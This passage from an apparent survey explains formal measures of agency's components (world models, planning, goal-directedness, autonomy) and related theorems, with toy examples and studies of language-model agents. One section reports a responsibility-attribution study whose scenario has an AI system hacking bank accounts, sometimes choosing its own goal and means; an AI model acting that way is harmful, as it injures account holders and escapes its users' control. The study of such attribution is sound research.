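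Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's mechanics. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the positions of planets in new ones with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for a formula to summarise its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two bodies' masses and r is the distance between them. The search produced a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. A comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

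Three of the five formulas did not include distance at all, and not knowing the planet's mass would not explain that. A network that knew everything else should still have made the force fall with the square of the distance. The comparison might seem unfair on mass, because the force depends on the planet's mass, which hardly affects its orbit, so a network that sees only orbits may have no way to learn it.

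The same method suggests what such networks learn instead. When Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed boards often contained errors but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. The networks had learned enough about the board for their original training task, and sometimes no more. This limited kind of world model can be accurate for one purpose and useless for another, so it helps to say which predictions or interventions a claimed model is supposed to support.

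### Both parts against the five marks

Planning and world-modelling have exact laws. Planning has the Bellman equation and the results on complexity. World-modelling has, among others, the Myhill–Nerode theorem from the 1950s, which is the basis of the Manhattan tests. The theorem implies that two states of a simple machine are truly different only if some sequence of inputs is possible from one but not the other.

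Planning and world-modelling can also be measured, but the measures work best where someone already knows the answer. An engineer can count the positions that Stockfish examines, and Vafa and colleagues could score a network's map because they had the real one. There is no single measure of planning in a trained network. Researchers use several experiments, which can give different results, as Sandmann and colleagues found, and not all researchers mean the same thing by "planning".

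World-modelling can occur without planning, as in a weather simulation that chooses nothing. Planning always needs some model, but the two can vary in quality independently. The taxi driver who misread the records planned correctly with a bad model. Someone with perfect information about flights and fares might still plan badly by never looking beyond the first trip.

The Bellman equation is a bridge principle because it gives the best action for any transition model and set of rewards. Some theorems go the other way and derive a world model from an agent's success at a wide range of tasks. The division also clears up part of an old dispute about whether chess networks plan or merely recognise patterns. People who disagree about the network of Ruoss and colleagues can agree that Stockfish searched during training, that nobody programmed the network to search during play, and that nobody has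 yet checked whether it learned to.

The Bellman equation does not let an observer identify the parts from behaviour alone. If the taxi driver takes the passenger to the suburbs, she may not have looked beyond the first trip, she may believe that the airport is quiet, or she may care much more about money now than money later. In a program designed as a planner, an engineer could check the depth of the search, the transition model and the rewards separately. A trained network has no labelled place for any of them, and its rewards may be the hardest to find, because they belong to the training procedure and need not appear in the network.

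## Goal-directedness: several formal measures and no agreed one

A trained network has no labelled place for its goals, so most formal measures of goal-directedness start from behaviour. They measure how well one can explain or predict what a system does by supposing that it has a goal. The idea comes from Dennett's account of when a system has beliefs and desires.

### The intentional stance

Dennett described several strategies for predicting a system. In the *physical stance*, one uses the laws of physics and what one knows about the system's material make-up. In the *design stance*, one assumes that the system works as its designer intended and predicts, for example, that an alarm clock will ring at the time someone set. In the *intentional stance*, one treats the system as a rational agent and predicts that it will do what it ought to do given its beliefs and desires.

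Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, adapt three of Dennett's examples to show when the intentional stance helps. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description "heat the room if it is too cold" and the intentional description "keep the room close to the set temperature" are about equally simple. A mechanical description of the network that proposed moves for AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short, although predicting a move from that description requires knowing a lot about Go.

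How useful the intentional stance is depends on who is predicting. Someone who could calculate the motion of every particle in a Go player's body would not need the stance. Each formal proposal replaces "useful" with something different that researchers can calculate or test.

### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues compare two hypotheses about a system. If it is a *device*, a rule links its inputs directly to its outputs. If it is an *agent*, it chooses outputs that serve some goal. Let D and G be the probabilities of the observed behaviour on the device and agent hypotheses. If both hypotheses start with a probability of 1/2, Bayes' rule gives

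P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypothesis, the triangle's next move depended on its last move and the type of cell in front of it. Under the agent hypothesis, the triangle headed for one of the balloons by a shortest route, with occasional mistakes. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, its moves were more than 900 times as probable under the agent hypothesis. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, they were over 200 million times as probable under the device hypothesis. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because a simple reactive rule would probably not have got it there at all.

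The result depends on which agents and devices the researchers consider. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. The test strongly favored the agent hypothesis when agents could switch goals, but it would have favored the device hypothesis if every agent had to keep a single goal. In another run, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall, and the test classified it as a device. But the researchers had included only balloons as possible goals, so the test could not have detected a goal of avoiding walls.

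A triangle that moved at random for 100 steps had a 92 per cent probability of being a device. But both hypotheses predicted its moves slightly worse than giving each direction a probability of 1/4 would have, so the 92 per cent means only that the device hypothesis was the less bad of the two. Orseau and colleagues call the result a subjective probability, which depends on the observer's background knowledge.

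### Would the system adapt?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit meets this definition, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it. Kenton and colleagues argue that a method based only on what a system actually does might mistake a rock for an agent if the rock happened to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock fails their definition because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

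In one of their examples, a mouse stands on the middle square of three, with cheese on the right 90 per cent of the time and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips and ends up on the side it didn't choose. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. Experimenters could put the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time instead, give the mouse many trials to learn this, and see whether it starts to choose left.

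A further experiment can show what the mouse adapts for. A mouse that wants cheese should also change direction if the ice makes it slip three times out of four. If the experimenters then deliver the cheese wherever the mouse ends up, and the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, it valued its position only as a means of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure built from such experiments identifies every decision and the outcomes it serves, but they have to assume, among other things, that every agent responds optimally to every change.

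A thermostat is not an agent by this definition, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was too cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a policy that stays fixed after training is generally not an agent, but the training process is.

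This is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether a finished AI system has goals. However, a system with fixed weights can sometimes still change its behaviour. For example, a language model may press a different button if told in its prompt that two buttons have swapped functions. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because one can tell them about such changes in words, so it would be natural to count the model's response as adapting too.

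The definition also depends on how researchers write the causal model, because it requires the model to have separate variables for the rules that govern the world, such as how often the mouse slips. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) show that the procedure finds an agent in a mouse example only when the model includes these variables.

### How much better than a guess?

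MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness by how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. They represent the goal as a utility function. Because a system may pursue a goal well or badly, they find the most random policy that achieves each possible average utility, which avoids assuming anything about the system except how well it does. These policies range from always making the best choice, through choosing at random, to always making the worst. The score is the accuracy of whichever of these policies best predicts the system's choices, minus the accuracy of a uniform guess.

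For a single choice between two options, one of which is rewarded, each of these policies takes the rewarded option with some probability r. If the system takes it 90 per cent of the time, its score is the largest value of

0.9 ln r + 0.1 ln(1 − r) − ln(1/2)

The best r is 0.9, which gives −0.325 + 0.693, or about 0.37. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

| How often the system takes the rewarded option | Score in nats |
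|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.37 |

The system in the last row gets the score it does because avoiding the reward nine times out of ten is as unlikely to happen by accident as taking it nine times out of ten. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such systems a negative score instead.

They prove that doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged and that a system always scores zero for an outcome it cannot affect. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions, so a perfect record on ten binary decisions can score 6.93. This makes a score hard to interpret without knowing how many decisions it covers.

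The score also depends on the candidate utility function. Suppose cheese appears equally often on the left and the right, and a mouse goes to it 90 per cent of the time. The mouse scores 0.37 for getting cheese. It scores 0 for being on the right, because it goes right half the time, so assuming it prefers the right doesn't help predict its choices. In one of MacDermott and colleagues' experiments, a program crossed a small windy grid beside a cliff, choosing at random a tenth of the time. It scored 2.4 for the rewards the researchers had set and 26.1 for the best-fitting utility function their algorithm found.

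An easy goal tends to give a lower score than a hard one, even if the system pursues both perfectly. When the researchers enlarged the target in the grid from one square to three, an optimal policy's score for reaching it fell from 37.8 to 16.8. More policies do well when the target is large, so success is weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it.

The choice of variables can make the measure trivial. If the utility function may depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. Shah used the same construction against coherence arguments. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by letting utility depend only on other variables, such as the states that the actions lead to. But a system's goal may depend on a variable the researchers left out, and then its score will be misleadingly low.

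### Can anyone measure it objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no one can. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A behavioural measure compares a system with a model of an agent, its surroundings and its possible goals.
2. No one can specify precisely which goals the model should contain, or how finely to describe them.
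3. Models in which agents influence one another are too hard to compute, so researchers use simpler models that leave this influence out.
4. Examining a system's internals does not solve the problem, because systems can implement the same goal in different ways and a goal may depend partly on the outside world.
5. On Dennett's account, several interpretations of the same behaviour can be equally valid.
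6. So a measure shows how well a chosen model fits a system, and not an objective property of the system.

The first premise is true of every measure described so far. Rajcic and Søgaard add cases in which they think such models fail. For example, if a grid contains no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. Every policy in that grid scores zero on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest possible score there, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. But zero here means only that the grid provides no evidence, and an experimenter can get some by adding cheese.

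The second premise is stronger. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or just the protein. Experiments can rule out some of these, for example by offering the mouse a choice of foods. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) helps a little because it treats goals as combinable, so that "run the Boston marathon" and "avoid injury" make up the goal of running the marathon without getting injured. One can test for the second part separately by seeing whether the runner stops when her knee hurts. But there is always another refinement to test, so no finite series of experiments will single out one description of the goal.

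Means and ends are also hard to separate. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions affect next week only through their effects on tomorrow, the agent's best goal-directedness score for outcomes tomorrow is at least as high as its best score for outcomes next week. A high score for tomorrow therefore does not show that the agent ultimately cares about tomorrow.

To support the third premise, Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This makes the best move hard to compute, but there can still be an objectively best move when no computer can find it, as in chess.

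For the fourth premise, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that goals leave no internal trace, since they acknowledge that the classifier may have failed for other reasons. The successful probes in chess and Sokoban used a network's activations instead of its weights.

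Their other example is a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. Nothing inside the mouse represents cheese, yet one might say it is looking for cheese, because in its usual surroundings the yellow things are cheese. An experimenter could offer it white cheese and a lemon. If it went to the lemon, we would know that color guides its search, though people might still disagree about what to call its goal.

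A measure can be relative to a stated set of goals without being arbitrary, and the fifth premise and the conclusion allow for this. Anyone who calculates the mouse's score for getting cheese with the same utility function, variables and surroundings will get 0.37. A body's relativistic mass likewise depends on the observer but is not a matter of opinion. The comparison is limited, because a formula converts relativistic mass from one observer to another, but no such formula converts a score for one set of goals into a score for another. We therefore learn very little when a researcher calls a system "highly goal-directed" without naming the goals.

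Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as tools if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings. By Chalmers's test, much of this dispute is about the word "objective", since both sides can agree that a score describes a relation between a system and a model. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather study goal-directed behaviour by simulating many agents together and observing features such as persistence, though someone would still have to decide what counts as persisting, and in what.

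### Tests that intervene

MacDermott and colleagues' measure covers only situations in which a system has been observed, so a goal may score well merely because it usually coincides with the system's real goal. They suggest that interventions might distinguish the two goals. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes intervention-based tests, to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from systems with mechanisms that store goals.

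In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed both a model's surroundings and its activations. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, to navigate to a goal square in grids of different sizes. Its performance did not change significantly when they reflected or rotated a grid, or swapped the start with the goal. This suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to accidental features of particular grids.

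The researchers then added a locked door and a key. The model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A test with only the original grids would not have revealed this behaviour.

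They also trained a probe to read the model's internal map of the grid. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. The model may therefore have been pursuing the goal using an inaccurate map, and a purely behavioural measure would have counted those moves against it. The evidence is limited. A wrong move can match the decoded map by chance, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good on an open grid. Across all moves, about 87 per cent of the model's choices fitted the real grid, compared with 82.5 per cent for the decoded map.

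To test whether the model uses the map, Arghal and colleagues replaced its activations with ones from runs where the goal or the model's position was different. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced every layer at once, either at the words describing the grid or just before the answer. Replacing a single layer at the points where the probe had decoded the map did not change them. So they showed that the map can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model uses it where they decoded it.

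### Four systems compared

Applying the three definitions to the same systems shows how far they differ. None of the three papers discusses a river, so the entries in the river row come from applying their definitions.

| System | Orseau and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | MacDermott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Borderline | Not an agent without its design process | Maximum score for keeping the room near the set temperature |
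| River | Device, like the falling stone | Not an agent | Maximum score for flowing downhill, if its direction at each point counts as a choice |
| Random policy | Probably a device, though neither hypothesis fits | Not an agent | Zero |
| Skilled player | Agent | A person is an agent; a fixed network generally is not | High score for winning, especially at a hard game |

Kenton and colleagues' definition excludes the river because the river does not adapt to where its course leads. If an earthquake turned the valley below a fork into a dead end, the river would still take the steeper channel into it. MacDermott and colleagues' measure does not exclude the river, or the marble that returns to the bottom of a bowl, because it compares the goal of moving downhill only with a random guess, which predicts their paths far less well. Orseau and colleagues' method can exclude both because it compares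 the goal with a physical rule that predicts their paths just as well or better.

### Goal-directedness against the five marks

Goal-directedness has several measures, but they give different results even for a thermostat. Lassiter and Bent divide goal-directed behaviour further, into intentionality, goal complexity, goal execution, resilience and adaptation. For intentionality, they cite a test from *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026) with five dimensions, including foresight and coherence. A goal-directedness score built this way would partly measure planning and coherence, so it could not show whether the three properties vary independently.

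Theorems about goal-directedness, such as the result about tomorrow and next week, apply to only one measure, and no law holds for all the measures. Goal-directedness can vary independently of planning, as bacteria and navigation apps show. It is harder to separate from ability, since a player who keeps losing may be unskilled or may not be trying. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore defines it as a system's propensity to use its abilities to pursue a given goal.

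The Bellman equation connects goals to actions, but the inference from actions to goals is much weaker because behaviour is provably consistent with more than one goal.

The division clears up the old question of whether a thermostat has a goal. The question may mean whether a goal gives the simplest explanation of what the thermostat does, whether the thermostat would adapt if its actions had different effects, or whether a goal predicts its behaviour better than chance. These questions can have different answers. Logicians concluded that they had a single concept of computability partly because their definitions applied to the same functions. The definitions of goal-directedness apply to different systems, which suggests that this component of agency may itself need splitting into senses.

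## Autonomy: a component that itself needs dividing

A passenger in a driverless taxi chooses the destination, and the car makes every decision after that. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, say that such cars need considerable autonomy in carrying out their tasks, although people still set the goals of most AI systems. Someone else might deny that a car is autonomous if it can't choose where to go. The working definition of autonomy as independence from outside control doesn't settle whether the car is autonomous, because people use "autonomy" to mean at least four things.

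### Four senses

*Unsupervised operation* means that nobody directs or checks a system while it works. A street lamp with a light sensor works this way for years, but it has little autonomy otherwise. Daylight determines when it is on, its designers chose its purpose, and it cannot repair itself.

*Internal determination* means that a system's behaviour depends more on its own state than on its surroundings. In a music box, the next note depends on the position of the cylinder and not on anything in the room. If a curator stands ready to stop the box, it has internal determination without unsupervised operation. It also has no goals of its own and does not maintain itself.

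*Goal origination* means that a system forms its own goals. A robot that picks a new task to practise each morning is autonomous in this sense even if an operator approves every movement, the movements depend mostly on what the robot's cameras show, and technicians keep it running. This sense is the hardest to isolate, because a goal must become part of the robot's internal state before it can affect what the robot does.

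*Self-maintenance* means that a system keeps itself in existence as something distinct from its surroundings. A yeast cell in a brewer's tank repairs its own membrane. But the brewer monitors the tank, the cell's activity depends largely on the sugar and warmth around it, and the cell does not choose any goals.

Autonomy therefore splits into senses, as probability did, even though it appears on lists of agency's components.

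### Measuring internal determination

Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, proposed a measure of how far a system determines its own next state. It uses *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If Sₙ is the system's state at step n and Eₙ is the state of its environment, the measure is

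Aₘ = I(Sₙ₊₁ ; Sₙ | Eₙ, Eₙ₋₁, …, Eₙ₋ₘ)

This is how much knowing the system's present state reduces our uncertainty about its next state if we already know the environment's last m + 1 states. The measure works well when the system cannot influence its environment. If the system fully controls its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues ignore the environment's history and use A* = I(Sₙ₊₁ ; Sₙ) instead.

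A toy example has four lamps, each of which receives a signal every minute. The signal is 1 or 0 with equal probability and doesn't depend on earlier signals.

| Lamp | What it does next | A₀, in bits | A*, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | Goes on if the signal is 1 and off if it is 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blinker | Switches every minute, whatever the signal | 1 | 1 |
| Sticky lamp | Keeps its present state 90% of the time, whatever the signal | 0.53 | 0.53 |
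| Push-button lamp | Switches if the signal is 1 and otherwise stays as it is | 1 | 0 |

Someone who knows the signal but not the sticky lamp's present state has 1 bit of uncertainty about its next state. Also knowing the present state reduces the uncertainty by about 0.53 bits, to −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The push-button lamp gets the same A₀ as the blinker, although the signal matters as much as the lamp's own state. Neither the state nor the signal alone helps predict what the lamp will do, but together they predict it perfectly. Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases one cannot attribute the result to the system or the environment alone. Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, therefore divide the information into parts. *Unique* information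 comes only from the system's state, *shared* information is available from either the system or the environment, and *synergistic* information requires both. A* adds the unique and shared parts. A₀ adds the unique and synergistic parts, so it counts both the blinker's 1 bit, which is unique, and the push-button lamp's, which is synergistic. Researchers have not agreed on how to calculate these parts in general.

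Shared information creates a different difficulty. Suppose the signal alternates between 1 and 0, and the blinker happens to blink in step with it. The blinker and the follower produce identical records, so any measure that uses only the records must give them the same score. An experimenter could tell them apart by changing the signal. Bertschinger and colleagues also define a causal version of their measure, for cases where we know how the system and its environment affect each other.

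In *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, Albantakis (2021) compared the two versions on small neural networks that she evolved to follow a path marked with left and right turns. The turn symbols had fixed meanings in one task, but in two others the meanings changed between trials, so a network usually did best by inferring and remembering them. She analysed the 97 networks that completed every path.

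When Albantakis took the last four inputs into account, the measure that uses only records gave about 0 bits for the task with fixed symbols and about 1 bit for the other two, and it differed little between networks that did the same task. The causal measure varied considerably between such networks. Two systems can therefore perform equally well but differ in how far they determine themselves.

The 1 bit was probably the remembered meaning of the symbols, which the networks had learned from their environment. If the calculation included enough past inputs, this bit might disappear and the measure detect only random noise inside the system. By that standard, a driver who stops at red lights because of lessons she took years ago is not acting autonomously. Albantakis thinks one may discount memory for some purposes but should not ignore it altogether.

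She also measured how far a network's internal units caused its movements, and this measure did not correlate with the other measures of autonomy. One network scored high on it but low on determining its own internal states, while another scored low on it and in the middle on determining its own states. Internal determination may therefore also need dividing, into control over internal states and control over actions.

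### Individuality, activity and norms

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) starts from self-maintenance and sets three conditions for agency. A system must define its own individuality, be an active source of its interaction with the environment, and regulate that interaction according to a norm.

Individuality requires more than a boundary that an observer has drawn. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace only because someone treats them as one. If every individual needed an observer in this way, each observer would need another, without end. A living cell avoids this regress because it makes its own membrane.

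Barandiaran and colleagues considered defining a source of activity by who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird acts while the wind does most of the work. Statistical influence doesn't serve either, since someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way. Their solution is that an agent sometimes changes the conditions of its interaction with the environment:

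dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)
dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)
Δp = H(S)

In the first two equations, the system S and the environment E affect each other under a set of conditions Q. In the last, the system changes some of those conditions, p, during a limited period. The diver does this when her muscles push her off the edge. After that, gravity drives her movement.

A norm is something the system can fail to meet. A planet cannot fail to obey the laws of nature, but a bacterium can fail to find food, and it will die if it keeps failing. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that the norm comes from the bacterium's own organisation rather than from an observer's opinion of how it should behave.

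| Case | Individual? | Source of the activity? | Meets its own norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell that passively absorbs useful molecules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten whose mother warms it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium that swims towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the bacterium counts as an agent in these examples. None of their cases lacks only individuality, because they treat individuality as a precondition for the other two.

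A car-assembling robot whose only norms are its designers' fails these conditions, however well it plans. People who care about what robots can do may reasonably find this too strict. Hunger strikers pose a different problem, since they act against their own survival. Barandiaran and colleagues can answer that people also acquire psychological and cultural norms, which sustain a way of life and not just a body. But these norms are harder to identify than a bacterium's need for food.

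Harry Frankfurt gave a different account of which desires are a person's own. In 1971 he distinguished wanting something from wanting to be moved by that desire. An unwilling addict wants the drug but wishes that this desire did not control him, so when he takes it he acts on a desire he rejects. Even with nobody supervising him, he may fail to govern himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* reports the complaint that the standard theory leaves out distinctively human agency, and Frankfurt's account offers one description of such agency. A common objection is that the account must also explain why the desire about a desire has authority. If someone had hypnotised the addict into wanting to be free of the drug, that desire would not obviously be more truly his than his desire for the drug.

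### Does autonomy depend on a frame of reference?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that measuring a system's agency requires some arbitrary choices, which together make up a reference frame. They adapt the work of Barandiaran and colleagues into four conditions for agency, and argue that each requires such a choice.

They begin with the boundary. A system may include the stick a person uses to feel her way or only the person, and it may include all the layers of a learning program's network or only the last few. This choice can matter a lot, as the lamps show. The follower scores 0 if the signal comes from its environment. If we count the device that sends the signal as part of the system, nothing relevant is left outside, and the system's present state gives 1 bit of information about its next state.

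But moving the boundary changes which system we are measuring, so the result can differ too. Abel and colleagues expect this reply and say that their case doesn't rest on the boundary alone. Barandiaran and colleagues would add that a cell determines its own boundary. That reply works well for cells, but less well for a spider and its web.

The next premise, about the source of action, relies on the fact that Kenton and colleagues' method identifies an agent, such as the mouse on the ice, only under some choices of causal variables. But these choices need not be equally good, since adding a variable for how slippery the ice is corrects an omission.

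Abel and colleagues point out that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, so we need a further principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. The same problem arises for the measures of goal-directedness. But we can judge such principles by how well they predict new behaviour, so the choice between them is not entirely arbitrary.

The last premise is that a system may count as adaptive or not, depending on which changes we care about. A thermostat responds to the temperature, but its rule for responding never changes. Chalmers's subscript gambit removes most of this dependence. If adaptive₁ means that outputs vary with inputs and adaptive₂ means that the rule itself changes with experience, the thermostat is adaptive₁ but not adaptive₂.

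So each condition depends on a choice, but Abel and colleagues have not shown that the choices are arbitrary. They say they have no formal definition of a frame and no proof of their claim.

Velocities and autonomy scores are both relative, but only velocities can be converted from one frame of reference to another without further information about how the parts interact. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30, we can add the two speeds to find that she moves at 31 relative to the ground. No such formula works for autonomy scores, because two lamps with the same score can have different scores once we include the device that sends the signal. The follower and a lamp that is always off both score 0, but including the device raises the follower's score to 1 and leaves the other lamp's at 0. To calculate the new scores, we need to know how the lamp and the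 signal behave together.

The relativity of autonomy causes more trouble than the relativity of velocity, but two people who know how a system works and state where they draw its boundary will still get the same score.

### Scales for AI systems

Practical scales of autonomy for AI systems mostly avoid these problems by grading how much people are involved. Presgraves describes two. Morris and others rank AI systems as tools, consultants, collaborators, experts and agents, and Feng and others rank the user's role from operator to observer. A system's rating on either scale depends on how people deploy it. If a company stops requiring its staff to approve each command that a coding program runs, the program counts as more autonomous on such a scale, even though the program hasn't changed.

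This is a weakness if we want to know what the program is like, but it makes the scales useful for deciding who should check its work. They measure unsupervised operation well, since anyone can see from the records how often a person had to approve or correct something. They provide little information about internal determination or self-maintenance.

Some scales also take into account who sets the goal. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts and rated from 0 to 100 how much the system and its user had caused the loss.

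| Who chose what | AI system | User |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the means | 62 | 82 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the means | 80 | 51 |
| AI chose the goal and the means | 78 | 48 |

The judgement reversed when the system chose the means, but letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference. This suggests that a scale with equal steps could misrepresent how people assign responsibility. The result comes from a single story about hacking, so it does not show that people never care whether a system chose its own goal.

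Presgraves tries to measure something closer to goal origination. His *Idle-Gap Test* removes every prompt, scheduled task and outside event, and checks whether the system still does anything that comes from its internal state. By his ratings, only the system he had built passed, while the three task agents he assessed, including Anthropic's Claude Code, did nothing while idle except what users had scheduled.

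The test distinguishes acting without a prompt from completing a long task without help, two abilities that many people confuse. But a system can pass even if a clock wakes it, as long as its internal state determines what it does next. A program that woke every hour and wrote a random sentence might therefore pass, although it would have no goals.

### When a part splits again

If one of the concepts produced by a split has to be split again, that does not by itself count against the first split. Black's distinction between heat and temperature survived the later division of his "quantity of heat" because neither of the new concepts was a kind of temperature.

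The senses of autonomy overlap with some of the other components of agency. Goal origination is partly a matter of goal-directedness. Self-maintenance, as Barandiaran and colleagues describe it, includes a norm that functions much like a goal. Ingel and colleagues also use a measure, related to A₀ and A*, whose positive values indicate how far a system models regularities in its environment, which is close to world-modelling. A single score for autonomy would therefore count some of the other components twice.

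This is evidence against treating autonomy as one component, but not against dividing agency. It supports Chan and colleagues' decision to leave autonomy off their list. One could treat goal origination as part of goal-directedness and study self-maintenance separately, mainly in living things. Unsupervised operation, like efficacy, depends on a system's circumstances, so the reason for excluding efficacy from the five parts also applies to it. Internal determination has the most exact measures of the four. But a blinking lamp has as much internal determination as anything with only two states can have, so this part could contribute to agency only in combination with the others.

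## Results that connect the components of agency

The Principal Principle states what credence a person should have if she knows the chance. No single result connects the components of agency as fully, but several theorems connect two or more of them. An influential one concerns success, and the idea behind it is that a system that reliably controls something must contain a model of it.

### The good regulator theorem

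Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to prove this for everything from air traffic control to the brain. In their setup, a system produces an event s, a regulator makes a response r, and the two together fix an outcome z. Regulation succeeds if the entropy of the outcomes,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

is as low as possible, which means that the outcomes vary as little as possible. The theorem states that the simplest regulator to achieve this always makes the same response to the same event, so that r = h(s) for some function h.

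To prove this, suppose a regulator that keeps the entropy of outcomes as low as possible sometimes responds to the same event in two ways that lead to different outcomes. Using the response whose outcome is already more common more often would make the outcomes more unequal in probability and so lower the entropy. But the entropy is already at its minimum, so all the regulator's responses to a given event must lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them.

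This result is weaker than the paper's title in several ways. A regulator with two identical heaters might choose between them at random and still keep the temperature steady, although no function links events to its responses. Conant and Ashby admit that such regulators are not models and call them unnecessarily complex. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that h, the function from events to responses, can also be constant. A shop awning that is always out keeps the window dry and shaded, and it counts as a model of the weather because its response is a function of the weather, even though that response never changes. Even when h is not constant, it links events to reactions, as a thermostat does, and need not predict anything.

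Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a result that covers every good regulator by changing what counts as a model. An observer first decides which joint states of the system and its environment are good. The system is a good regulator if there is a set of good joint states that the system and environment never leave once they are in it. The observer then treats each internal state as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in that set. They prove that these beliefs always change consistently, meaning that the new belief never excludes a possibility that the old belief and the latest sensor reading leave open. The new belief may include extra possibilities, as if the system had forgotten something.

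A thermostat is either heating or idle. Each minute, the room warms by one degree while the thermostat is heating and cools by one degree while it is idle. The thermostat switches to idle when it reads 21 °C and to heating when it reads 19 °C. Once this cycle is running, the thermostat is heating only at 19 or 20 degrees and idle only at 20 or 21. An observer can therefore say that, while heating, the thermostat believes the room is at 19 or 20. If its next reading is 20, it keeps heating, and its belief still includes 20. If the reading is 21, it becomes idle, and its new belief includes 21.

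The theorem also applies to a doorstop, which has only one internal state. We can interpret the doorstop as believing that the door is in one of the acceptable positions, but this belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such an interpretation trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They have no measure of how trivial an interpretation is, and they stress that an observer who chose a different closed set would attribute different beliefs to the same system. So successful regulation guarantees that we can describe a system as having a model, but not that it models the world in the sense of having an internal structure that predicts.

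### Coping with interventions

Later theorems have stronger assumptions and stronger conclusions about the system. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider a system that still makes good decisions after an intervention on its environment, provided it is told what has changed.

A simplified case shows how an agent's decisions reveal a causal model. Suppose a doctor predicts whether each patient on a ward will have a fever, always choosing the likelier outcome. A colleague tells her that a random fraction q of the patients have taken a drug that reliably prevents fever. If she switches from "fever" to "no fever" when q passes 37.5 per cent, her decisions imply that an untreated patient has a 0.8 chance of fever, because the two outcomes are equally likely at the switch and 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5.

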